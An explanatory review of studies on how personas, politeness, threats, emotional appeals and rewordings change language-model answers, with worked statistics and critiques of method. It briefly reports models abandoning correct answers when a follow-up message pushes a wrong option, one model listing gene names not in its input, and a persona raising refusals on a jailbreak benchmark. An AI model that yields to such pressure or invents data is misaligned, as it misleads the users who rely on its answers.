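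The gains from expert personas are in tone, format and refusals. Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in eight categories, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 10. Scores rose in five categories, including extraction of information from text (+0.65), science and technology (+0.60) and reasoning (+0.40). In the writing category, one email gained a subject line and a numbered list of points for feedback. The coding score fell by 0.65. These differences are uncertain because each category has only ten conversations. The paper gives a margin of ±1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B's coding score with the persona. Mistral-7B scored lower with expert personas in all eight categories, including writing, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16.

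The effect on refusals was larger. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the model's refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts meant to get around safety training. But this persona describes someone who looks for harmful requests and keeps firm boundaries, so it amounts to an instruction to refuse them. All three safety benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they do not measure whether the model also refused more harmless ones.

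Hu and colleagues propose, as a possible explanation, that a persona activates an "instruction-following mode" at the expense of factual recall, which models acquire in pre-training. Their evidence is indirect. Longer personas lowered MMLU accuracy more, and models with more training in following system prompts had larger drops in accuracy and larger increases in refusals. Hu and colleagues did not measure any such mode inside the models or compare personas with other instructions of the same length.

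The results also fit a simpler explanation, that any change to the system prompt disturbs these small models. In the table, the expert persona matched to the subject did about as badly as the average persona. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B's default system prompt with an empty one also lowered its MMLU accuracy by 4.4 points.

### Why low-knowledge personas might do more harm

The Wharton results are lopsided, since expert personas rarely helped but low-knowledge ones often hurt. The source-inference formula offers a possible explanation, though no experiment has confirmed it. In the previous section's invented example, careful sources are right 80% of the time and casual ones 50%, and the expert phrase is 20 times as common in careful sources (0.2 against 0.01). If post-training has already raised the share of careful sources to 0.95, the phrase lifts accuracy only from 0.785 to 0.799. A low-knowledge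 phrase of equal strength is 20 times as common in casual sources, so the share of careful sources falls to:

(0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.487

Accuracy falls with it:

0.487 × 0.8 + 0.513 × 0.5 ≈ 0.646

The next table adds the same calculation for a model that starts with the earlier share of 0.1, as a base model might.

| Starting share of careful sources | Accuracy with no phrase | With the expert phrase | With the low-knowledge phrase |
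|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (post-trained) | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.646 |
| 0.1 (base model) | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

In the post-trained model, the expert phrase adds about 1.4 points and the opposite phrase takes away about 14. Post-training has left almost no room for improvement. An effect of 1.4 points would also be too small for the Wharton experiment to detect.

The base model shows the reverse pattern, with a gain of 18 points and a loss of 3, so researchers could test the explanation by giving the same phrases to a base model and its post-trained version and checking whether the imbalance changes direction. The Wharton group, Hu and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues all used post-trained models.

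The example can't explain a fall in accuracy after a relevant expert phrase, unless such phrases are more common in careless text than in careful text. It also doesn't explain why a young-child persona improves Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. The toddler result has a simpler explanation, which is that a model following an instruction to be a confused four-year-old will write wrong answers whatever it infers about the source. Researchers can't separate these explanations using accuracy scores alone and would have to look at the model's activations. A later section describes directions in the activations that are associated with personas.

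### Is it the persona or the added text?

Adding a persona also makes the prompt longer and moves everything after it, so an experiment that compares a persona with no persona changes two things at once. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) shows why this matters. It had GPT-4.1 play the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. One version swapped the labels, so that the option called "Cooperate" had the higher payoff. Without a persona, the model chose "Defect" in all 40 decisions. Putting any of sixteen persona sentences in front reversed the choice.

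Nakajima warns against concluding that a personality made the model more attentive to its payoff or more cooperative. He did not test a meaningless prefix with the same length, punctuation and position, so any added sentence might have caused the reversal. In the same study, rewording and moving one sentence about the chance of another round raised cooperation from 0 of 40 decisions to 37 of 40 without a persona.

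With such a filler text, the total effect of a persona splits into two parts:

(persona − no added text) = (filler − no added text) + (persona − filler)

Each term is the model's accuracy with that prompt. The first bracket on the right is the effect of adding text, and the second is the effect of the persona's content. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model scores 70% with no added text, 67% with filler and 69% with an expert persona. The usual comparison, between the expert persona and no added text, would show a one-point loss. That loss combines a three-point loss from adding text with a two-point gain from the persona's content.

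None of the larger experiments included a true filler, but some of their comparisons come close. The Wharton expert prompts share one template and differ mainly in the name of the field, so the finding that a matching field brought no gain is about content. The name and colour prompts in *Principled Personas* are short sentences, like the expert labels. They lowered accuracy on average while the expert labels did not, which suggests that an expert label helps a little compared with other text of similar length. However, these prompts are imperfect fillers because a favourite colour still has meaning.

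*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) reports that the same role prompt can give significantly different results in different languages. Although Qwen3's training data included a great deal of Chinese text, the model did worse with role prompts in Chinese than in some other languages.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), the most positive recent result, claims 12–44% higher accuracy across 20 models and seven benchmarks for prompts that combine a role with a request to reason step by step. This is evidence about roles only if the comparison prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, because that request can raise accuracy by itself.

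### Open-ended work and newer models

Most people who give a model a role want a plan, a review or advice, and such tasks have no answer key. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 such questions and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5. A general expert label raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. Expert roles did best on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology. Plain prompts did better when the user wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

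Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on real requests in which users had assigned a role, and on versions of the same requests with the role removed. In one pair, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist". They also added the same checkable rules, such as a word count or a forbidden word, to both versions. A program checked whether the responses followed these rules, and a model graded the rest against a checklist. The table gives the change in percentage points when the role was present, for four of the eight models.

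| Model | Expert depth | Correctness in the field | Obeying all explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |

The correctness column is the least reliable, because the average effect changed sign when Ji and colleagues used other models as graders. The gain in depth held up with other graders, and three human annotators agreed well with the original grader on depth. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not show this gain. The loss in the last column appeared in all eight models and did not depend on a grader's judgement or on the length of the answers. The loss was largest for rules about the body of the text.

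This complicates Hu and colleagues' finding that personas improve format. An expert persona may please a grader by making an answer look more like a professional document, but also make the model less likely to follow the format the user specified. Answers with a role also contained slightly more unsupported specifics, such as statistics and named institutions, but the difference disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length.

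Asking a model to write like a particular source also does not guarantee that it will. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave 600 questions about personal conflicts to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models told to answer in English as a native speaker of another language, such as Korean, gave less concrete advice and recommended confrontation more often than when they answered in that language.

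Developers have nevertheless recommended giving models roles. When Basil and colleagues published their study in December 2025, Google's Vertex AI guide listed assigning a role as a best practice, Anthropic's documentation had a template that began "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's materials suggested "You are a world-class Python developer". Basil and colleagues advise organisations to work on task-specific instructions and examples instead, though they accept that a persona can help with tone and perspective.

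*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* recommends giving the model a role only when the role specifies a perspective, criteria and a responsibility. It gives "Act as an expert CFO and review this plan" as an example that is too vague. A more useful prompt would ask the model to review the plan as a finance director who has to decide whether the company could still pay its debts if sales fell by a fifth. Most of the benefit probably comes from the question about debts, which would work just as well without the job title.

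## Do politeness, threats and emotional appeals make a difference?

Many users believe that a chat model gives better answers if they thank it, offer it money, threaten it or tell it that someone's job depends on the answer. Like an expert label, such an appeal adds no information about the question. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) was an early test of a social media claim that offering a tip produces better responses. Its prompts ranged from a refusal to tip to a promise of $1,000 for a perfect response.

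Politeness, threats and emotional appeals have mostly changed models' average accuracy by less than three percentage points in recent tests with an answer key, and often by less than one. They change the answers to individual questions and the length of answers much more, and could also affect tone.

### EmotionPrompt

The best-known positive result comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method called EmotionPrompt. Drawing on psychological theories of motivation, the researchers wrote eleven sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to the end of ordinary prompts. They tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks from Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on the simpler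 tasks and 115% on the harder ones.

These figures match the results for the best of the eleven sentences. The table gives average scores for the six models. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to human experts.

| Tasks | Original prompt | Average of 11 sentences | Best of 11 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples in the prompt | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
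| Instruction Induction, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, prompts written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, prompts written by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The 115% appears to be the mean of two relative gains, 17% for prompts written by people and 213% for prompts written by a program. The second gain is so large because the original score was barely better than guessing.

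A user who adds one of the emotional sentences without knowing which works best should expect the average result. With no examples in the prompt, the average gain was 0.33 points, and three of the six models did worse, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96. With five examples, all six models improved, by 2.05 points on average. Li and colleagues also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to open-ended questions, and the emotional prompts raised the ratings by 10.9% on average.

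### Average accuracy in later tests

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, offered money to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a grid. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there was no payment. Two more each combined one of these statements with the claim that the model was a human participant in an experiment. The fifth mentioned neither payment nor being human. Each model did each task 20 times with each prompt. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% for all five prompts.

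Belotti and colleagues also compared the prompts for each model on each task, because an average over 23 models could hide opposite effects. Most differences were within 10 points, or two answers out of 20, and a model that did better when offered pay on one task often did worse on another. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, no difference between prompts was significant. Some of their published p-values are greater than 1, which is impossible, but every estimated difference is smaller than its standard error. The models had room to improve, since without any appeal they averaged only 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros.

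Insults and threats also had little effect on average accuracy. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) put one of seven opening sentences or short passages before 570 questions from MMLU and ran each version ten times. The very rude opening began "Are you completely stupid?", and the threatening one warned that after a wrong answer "your environment will be wiped and permanently terminated".

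| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 88.63% | 86.30% | 89.21% | 86.84% |
| Very polite | 88.47% | 86.31% | 88.49% | 86.49% |
| Polite | 88.70% | 86.18% | 89.00% | 87.72% |
| Neutral | 87.84% | 86.37% | 90.12% | 88.25% |
| Rude | 89.04% | 86.79% | 87.65% | 85.26% |
| Very rude | 88.16% | 86.98% | 87.74% | 85.96% |
| Threatening | 88.72% | 86.91% | 88.56% | 87.02% |

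GPT-4o did best with the rude opening and worst with the neutral one, but the 1.2-point gap is about seven questions out of 570. Its accuracy varied by more than that across ten runs with the neutral opening, from 86.84% to 89.12%. Both Gemini models, by contrast, did best with the neutral opening and worst with the rude one, though the difference was small.

The openings differ in more than tone. The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", while the system prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Since Kumar and Dobariya used only one opening per tone, the results may reflect this conflict rather than the rudeness.

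Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, used a greater variety of sentences. They had GPT-4o write short expressions of six emotions, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", and placed them before the questions. In most comparisons across six benchmarks and three models, accuracy stayed close to its level without the sentence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the DeepSeek model scored 94.97% without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. The largest change on GSM8K among four models was a fall of 1.8 points, when GPT-OSS received an angry sentence.

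Stronger wording, such as "extremely angry", made little further difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o. The effects were larger on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

Discouragement has a clearer effect than encouragement. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested ten appeals on five models and had a language model grade the answers. Encouraging or pressuring the models, for example with a $1,000 reward or a punishment, had mixed effects. But when told that the task was meaningless or that there was "no point in trying hard", all five models wrote shorter and worse answers. As with low-knowledge personas, the models may simply be following an instruction, since telling a model not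 to try hard is more or less asking for a careless answer.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100. Across tasks, these ratings had a positive correlation of about 0.33 with grades. The reward and the punishment raised the ratings but did not reliably improve the answers, so a rise in stated motivation is poor evidence that an appeal works.

### Gains and losses on single questions

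An appeal, like a persona, can have large effects on individual questions but little effect on average. In this example with invented figures, a model answers four questions many times, with and without a threat in the prompt.

| Question | Correct without the threat | Correct with the threat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | −60 points |
| 2 | 20% | 75% | +55 points |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
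| 4 | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 0 |

The large loss on question 1 and the gains on questions 2 and 4 cancel exactly.

In Kumar and Dobariya's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 25 questions wrong with the rude opening that it got right with the neutral one. Its total number of correct answers fell by only 17, so it must also have got eight questions right with the rude opening that it got wrong with the neutral one. One of the 25 was a physics question involving a moving truck. The model got the right answer with the neutral opening after a calculation of 10,358 tokens. With the rude one, it applied a standard formula, ignored the truck's speed and got the wrong answer in 435 tokens.

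Such changes are most likely when a model's top answers have nearly equal scores, because a small shift in the scores can then change the answer. Random variation between runs can also change it.

If the gains were predictable, a user could add an appeal only where it helps. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a small network, EmotionRL, which chooses one of the six emotions based on the question. On five benchmarks, it did at least as well as the average result from using the same emotion for every question, and its gains over using no emotion were modest. This suggests that some of the variation is predictable, but not that the emotion itself helps, since a network that chose among six emotionless sentences might do as well.

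### The length and quality of answers

Belotti and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a model has no effort to hold back, since each query starts a fixed computational process. The process is fixed for a single token, but a prompt that leads to a longer answer also leads to more computation.

Kumar and Dobariya found that tone affected length much more than accuracy. GPT-4o's answers averaged 291 tokens with the flattering opening and 223 with the rude one. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens with the neutral opening and 2,195 with the polite one. Longer answers were not reliably more accurate, since Gemini was most accurate with the neutral opening, which also produced its shortest answers.

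On real requests, politeness may shorten answers slightly. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, took 15,961 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each one, making polite prompts plain and plain prompts polite. The two versions of each prompt differed in length by at most five tokens. After adjusting for prompt length, the polite versions led to answers about 14 tokens (roughly 3%) shorter. In Kumar and Dobariya's test, by contrast, GPT-4o's answers were longer with the polite openings than with the neutral one. Alavi and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about politeness itself because it tests small changes in wording, such as "could you please", across thousands of requests, but it covers only one older model.

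Tone may also matter when a user asks for a revision. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked people to write a public statement for a toy company with GPT-4o and then request two rounds of improvements. Some participants praised the model, some expressed anger, some blamed it by telling it to be ashamed, and others stayed neutral. Four raters who did not know the participants' tone scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 after neutral requests. Only praise and anger differed significantly from neutral. Answer length did not differ significantly.

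But the participants wrote their own messages, so those who praised or criticised the model may also have given it more useful feedback. The effect remained when Bernays and colleagues adjusted for message length, but they would need to hold the feedback constant to isolate the effect of emotion. They also found that people who had blamed ChatGPT later wrote more hostile emails to a fictional subordinate than people who had praised it.

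### English, Hindi and Spanish

The effect of politeness also seems to depend on the language. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. Their prompts ranged from apologetic requests to insults, and came either at the start of a conversation or after a polite or rude exchange. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by averaging eight automatic measures, including readability, conciseness and grammar. None of these measures tests whether the answer is correct.

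The politeness of the prompt had a significant effect only in Spanish, where responses to blunt challenges such as "Seriously? You don't already know" scored 0.068 higher than responses to friendly requests. In English, only the tone of the earlier conversation mattered, and responses scored 0.030 higher after a polite conversation than after a rude one. Neither had a significant effect in Hindi.

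Mehta and colleagues attribute the Spanish result to a cultural preference for direct speech, but the scoring method could also explain it. The method uses a readability formula devised for English that gives higher scores to short words and sentences, so a blunt prompt could raise the score just by making the model write more simply.

### Testing many wordings

Anyone who tries enough wordings will probably find one that seems to work. Suppose a researcher tests eleven phrases that have no effect, each at the usual 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one phrase appears to have an effect is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

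The winning phrase's score will also tend to be too high, because the researcher chose it partly for its good luck. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then for eleven equally good phrases:

expected best score ≈ true score + 1.6 × standard error

If eleven phrases had no effect and each was measured with a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of them would still appear to add about 2.4 points. The best-of-eleven results for EmotionPrompt are biased upward in the same way, though by an unknown amount.

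One remedy is to choose the phrase on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. Pavlichenko and Ustalov did this with image keywords, and their best keyword set kept most of its advantage on new descriptions.

Another remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons, for example by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. When the opening changed from neutral to rude, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 25 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and eight right that it had previously missed. If tone had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time. But seven tones make 21 pairs, and this pair had the largest difference in accuracy. Multiplying 0.5% by 21 gives about 10%, which is weak evidence. The ten runs don't strengthen it, because this model's results were identical in every run.

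Mehta and colleagues ran three main tests in each of three languages. If we multiply the p-values by nine to correct for the number of tests, the effect of politeness in Spanish is still significant (p rises from 0.001 to 0.009), but the effect of earlier conversation in English is not (p rises from 0.019 to 0.17).

Even a significant difference between rude and polite prompts may come from the wording of one particular sentence. To attribute it to rudeness, a researcher would need to test several rude sentences, each giving the same instructions as a polite counterpart, and find the difference with most of them.

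## Why can a rewording that keeps the meaning change the answer?

"What is the capital of France?" and "Name France's capital city" mean the same thing to a reader, but they are different sequences of tokens, so a model computes different activations for them and may give the same answer a different probability. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's outputs change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning.

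Some experiments have found that rewording a prompt changes accuracy by tens of percentage points. Part of this came from how researchers scored the answers. With better scoring, average accuracy changes much less, but the answers to individual questions still change fairly often.

### Formatting and paraphrase experiments

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. Starting from a layout such as "Passage: … || Answer: …", their software varied the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering. The worked examples in the prompt stayed the same. For each task, they measured the spread:

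spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random formats, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread was 76 points, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning. The best formats for one model were often not the best for another, so the result of comparing two models could depend on the format.

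The spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats, so it overstates the difference a user would usually see. If the accuracies of ten formats follow a normal distribution, a spread of 7.5 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and two formats chosen at random would differ by about 2.7 points on average.

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character between worked examples, testing 30 options that included a new line, a comma and a hash sign. The table gives the results on MMLU and the spread on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

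| Model | Worst on MMLU | Best on MMLU | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (new line) | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) | 45.6 | – |

The spread was much smaller on ARC-Challenge than on MMLU, so a model's spread depends on the benchmark. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and without it the standard deviation would be less than 6 points.

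A paraphrase can have an even larger effect on a narrower measure. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in six African languages. After a model had answered correctly, a follow-up message presented a particular wrong option as correct, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to it. In Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B switched in 34 of 48 cases (70.8%) with the original message and in 2 of 48 (4.2%) with a paraphrase.

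The scoring program could read all 48 pairs, so unreadable answers cannot explain the difference. But the paper does not include the paraphrase, so readers cannot check whether it endorsed the wrong answer as strongly as the original did. Awuni and colleagues present the case as a warning about wording. Several of their other models gave too few readable answers for a stable comparison.

Their larger experiment used English follow-up messages and 1,415 cases. It compared messages that called the wrong option correct with messages that only suggested it. Models chose the wrong option more often when the message called it correct. The increase was 42.5 points with "Correct answer:", 28.5 points with "The correct answer is" and 20.1 points with "Treat … as the correct answer", so the largest increase was about twice the smallest.

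### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Many tests are scored by software that doesn't judge answers as a person would. In multiple-choice tests, the software often compares the probabilities of the answer options, without the model writing a reply. In other tests, it looks for words that match a reference answer. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a common word-matching score gives it half marks. Rewording a prompt can make the model phrase a correct answer differently, which the software then records as a fall in accuracy.

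In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the measured sensitivity comes from such scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. The models always produced the most probable token, so random sampling played no part. Where possible, the researchers scored the answers both with the usual rigid method and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared the meaning of each answer with the correct one.

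On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model as judge, the standard deviation was about 0.5 points. The same change in scoring reduced the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised its average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.9%, which suggests that rigid scoring had missed many correct answers.

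Model rankings also became more stable. The middle columns of the next table give the average correlation between the rankings of the same four open-weight models under different templates, where 1 means an identical order. The last column comes from a separate check in which three people judged Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model as judge | Questions with the same verdict for all 12 templates |
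|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The last column shows how much sensitivity remains. Gemma-2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, but its answers to 7 of the 50 questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. On the harder GPQA Diamond, this happened on 24 of 50. Across all six benchmarks, the answers to 73% of questions were either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve. Wording alone doesn't explain all of the remaining 27%, because the templates for the MATH benchmark also used different worked examples.

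For comparing models, these results support Hua and colleagues' conclusion that scoring has exaggerated prompt sensitivity. They are less reassuring for a user who asks a single question, because a rewording can still change that answer even if gains and losses cancel out in the average.

The objection probably applies to at least part of the earlier results. Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked answer options by probability, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. The scores in the single-character experiment also look low. Llama-3.1-8B reached 52.0% on MMLU with its best character, but scored 68.4% without a persona in the study by Hu, Rostami and Thomason. The two studies used different prompts, so the gap could have several causes. For example, an unusual character may have led models to write answers in a form that the software did not recognise. Scoring the same answers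 by meaning would show how much of the 16 to 46 point difference remains.

Answer matching is a less likely explanation when the output is a list of exact names. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two similar prompts. The overlap between the two lists, measured as the number of shared genes divided by the total number of distinct genes, was 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (equivalent to 17 shared genes), 0.08 for Gemini 3 (3 shared genes) and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 (all 20).

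Each model gave nearly identical lists when Riasat repeated the same prompt ten times, so chance does not explain Gemini's result. But one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised effect size, which are different ways to rank genes. Claude's perfect overlap does not show that its answers were accurate, since its lists in a related ranking task consisted of gene names that were not in the table.

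Changes in layout do not always have the expected effect. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) had two GPT models turn verbal theories into sets of equations. One layout used connected prose, and the other put the same statements under headings such as "HOLD FIXED". He predicted that the headings would make the two models' equations more alike, but the results did not meet his preregistered criteria. The layout may still have changed the equations in other ways.

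### From different vectors to different probabilities

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of how a rewording reaches the output. They compare the vector that the original prompt produces at some layer, h₀, with the vector that the reworded prompt produces there, h₁:

Δh = h₁ − h₀

The later layers turn this vector into the probability of the next token, y. For a small Δh, one can approximate the effect of those layers with a straight line, in the same way that a short piece of a curve looks straight. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

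log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh

Here g is the gradient. For each number in h₀, it contains the rate at which the log probability changes as that number changes. The dot stands for the dot product.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is never greater than the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives an approximate upper bound:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

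An example with invented vectors of only two numbers shows what the bound means. Let g be (0.3, −0.1).

| Δh | Bound, ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖ | Estimated change, g · Δh |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| (1, 3) | 1.00 | 0 |

A change of 0.5 in log probability multiplies the probability by about 1.65. The vector (1, 3) is longer and has a higher bound, but its direction has no effect on this token's probability. A low bound guarantees a small change, but the change can also be small when the bound is high.

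The bound would be low for two prompts with the same meaning if the model gave them nearly the same vector, but next-token prediction doesn't require this. The word "Answer:" at the end of a prompt gives the model strong evidence about what comes next, though a reader may regard it as decoration. Two wordings of a question can also come from different kinds of document, which continue in different ways.

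Liu and Chu measured both parts of the bound in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the length of Δh rose from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still increased. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound tended to be more sensitive on an existing measure. Typing errors usually moved the vectors more than stray spaces and punctuation did, and replacing a few words with synonyms moved them least. A typing error can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens.

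They conclude that language models spread prompts with the same meaning apart, unlike an image classifier they trained, which gathered pictures of the same class. One weakness of this comparison is that they scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before measuring distances. They can't have done this for the language models, because vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart and the language models had a distance of 70. The residual stream is a running total, and its vectors often get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even if they point in increasingly similar directions.

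Liu and Chu also tested the account by running the original prompt and, at one layer, replacing its vector with the one from the reworded prompt, which made Δh zero at that layer. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had differed by 2.49 on average between the two prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73. This is good evidence that the difference between the vectors helps cause the difference in output. It does not show that the length of Δh in particular matters, because the replacement also removes its direction.

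The approximation may also be inaccurate because a straight line fits a curve well only over short distances, and a distance of 70 may be too far. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the first-order expansion can introduce errors and plan to add higher-order terms.

They also consider only the next token, which may not show which answer the model will give. Suppose, with invented figures, that after one prompt the next token is "A" with probability 60% and "B" with probability 20%. After a reworded prompt, the model usually begins with "The answer is", so those probabilities fall to 6% and 2%. The log probability of "A" has dropped by 2.3, but "A" is still three times as likely as "B". Some of the twelve templates end with "Answer:" and others with the last option, so shifts like this probably contribute to the measured sensitivity. A judge that scores by meaning would ignore them.

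A rewording changes the answer only if it shifts the options' log probabilities by different amounts. If A's log probability exceeds B's by m, B overtakes A only when the rewording raises B's log probability by more than m relative to A's. As with changes of tone, a reversal is most likely when the top answers have nearly equal scores, which may be why verdicts varied most on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the multiple-choice sets.

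### Are better prompts more stable?

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the words that make a prompt stable. The study took 12,000 instructions, including requests for code, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts. Qwen-Plus answered them, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100, with the most weight on accuracy and relevance. For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the eleven scores and found this relation:

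mean score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in mean scores. The paper calls this relationship a scaling law and argues that prompts with higher average performance are more robust.

The limit on the scores could produce much of this relation by itself. If all eleven versions score 94, the mean is 94 and the standard deviation is 0. If two of them score 50 instead, the mean falls to 86 and the standard deviation rises to about 17. A few bad answers therefore lower the mean and raise the variation, whatever their cause. Each point in the analysis is also a different instruction, so the line may mainly separate easy tasks from hard ones. Some variants also changed the meaning by adding irrelevant background or making the request deliberately vague.

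Xie and colleagues then compared the wording of stable, high-scoring instructions with the rest. Technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" were more common in the stable group. This could again reflect the type of task, but they also tested the effect of the wording by having a program add such terms and directions to other prompts. In code generation, the variation in scores fell by 40.7%, and the mean stayed the same or improved.

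That is better evidence than the correlation, but the program did more than reword prompts. It might turn "fix the code" into a request to debug the code according to syntax standards, or ask for a step-by-step derivation. These additions specify what the answer should contain, so the result fits the earlier distinction between words that specify and words that praise.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, are more interested in the direction of a change than in its size. They argue that a prompt frames a task by making some relations or pieces of evidence more prominent. In one experiment, a model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences stayed the same, while the prompt emphasised support, conflict or missing information. They measured the effect on each label c as:

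shift = P(model chooses c | prompt that emphasises c) − P(model chooses c | neutral prompt)

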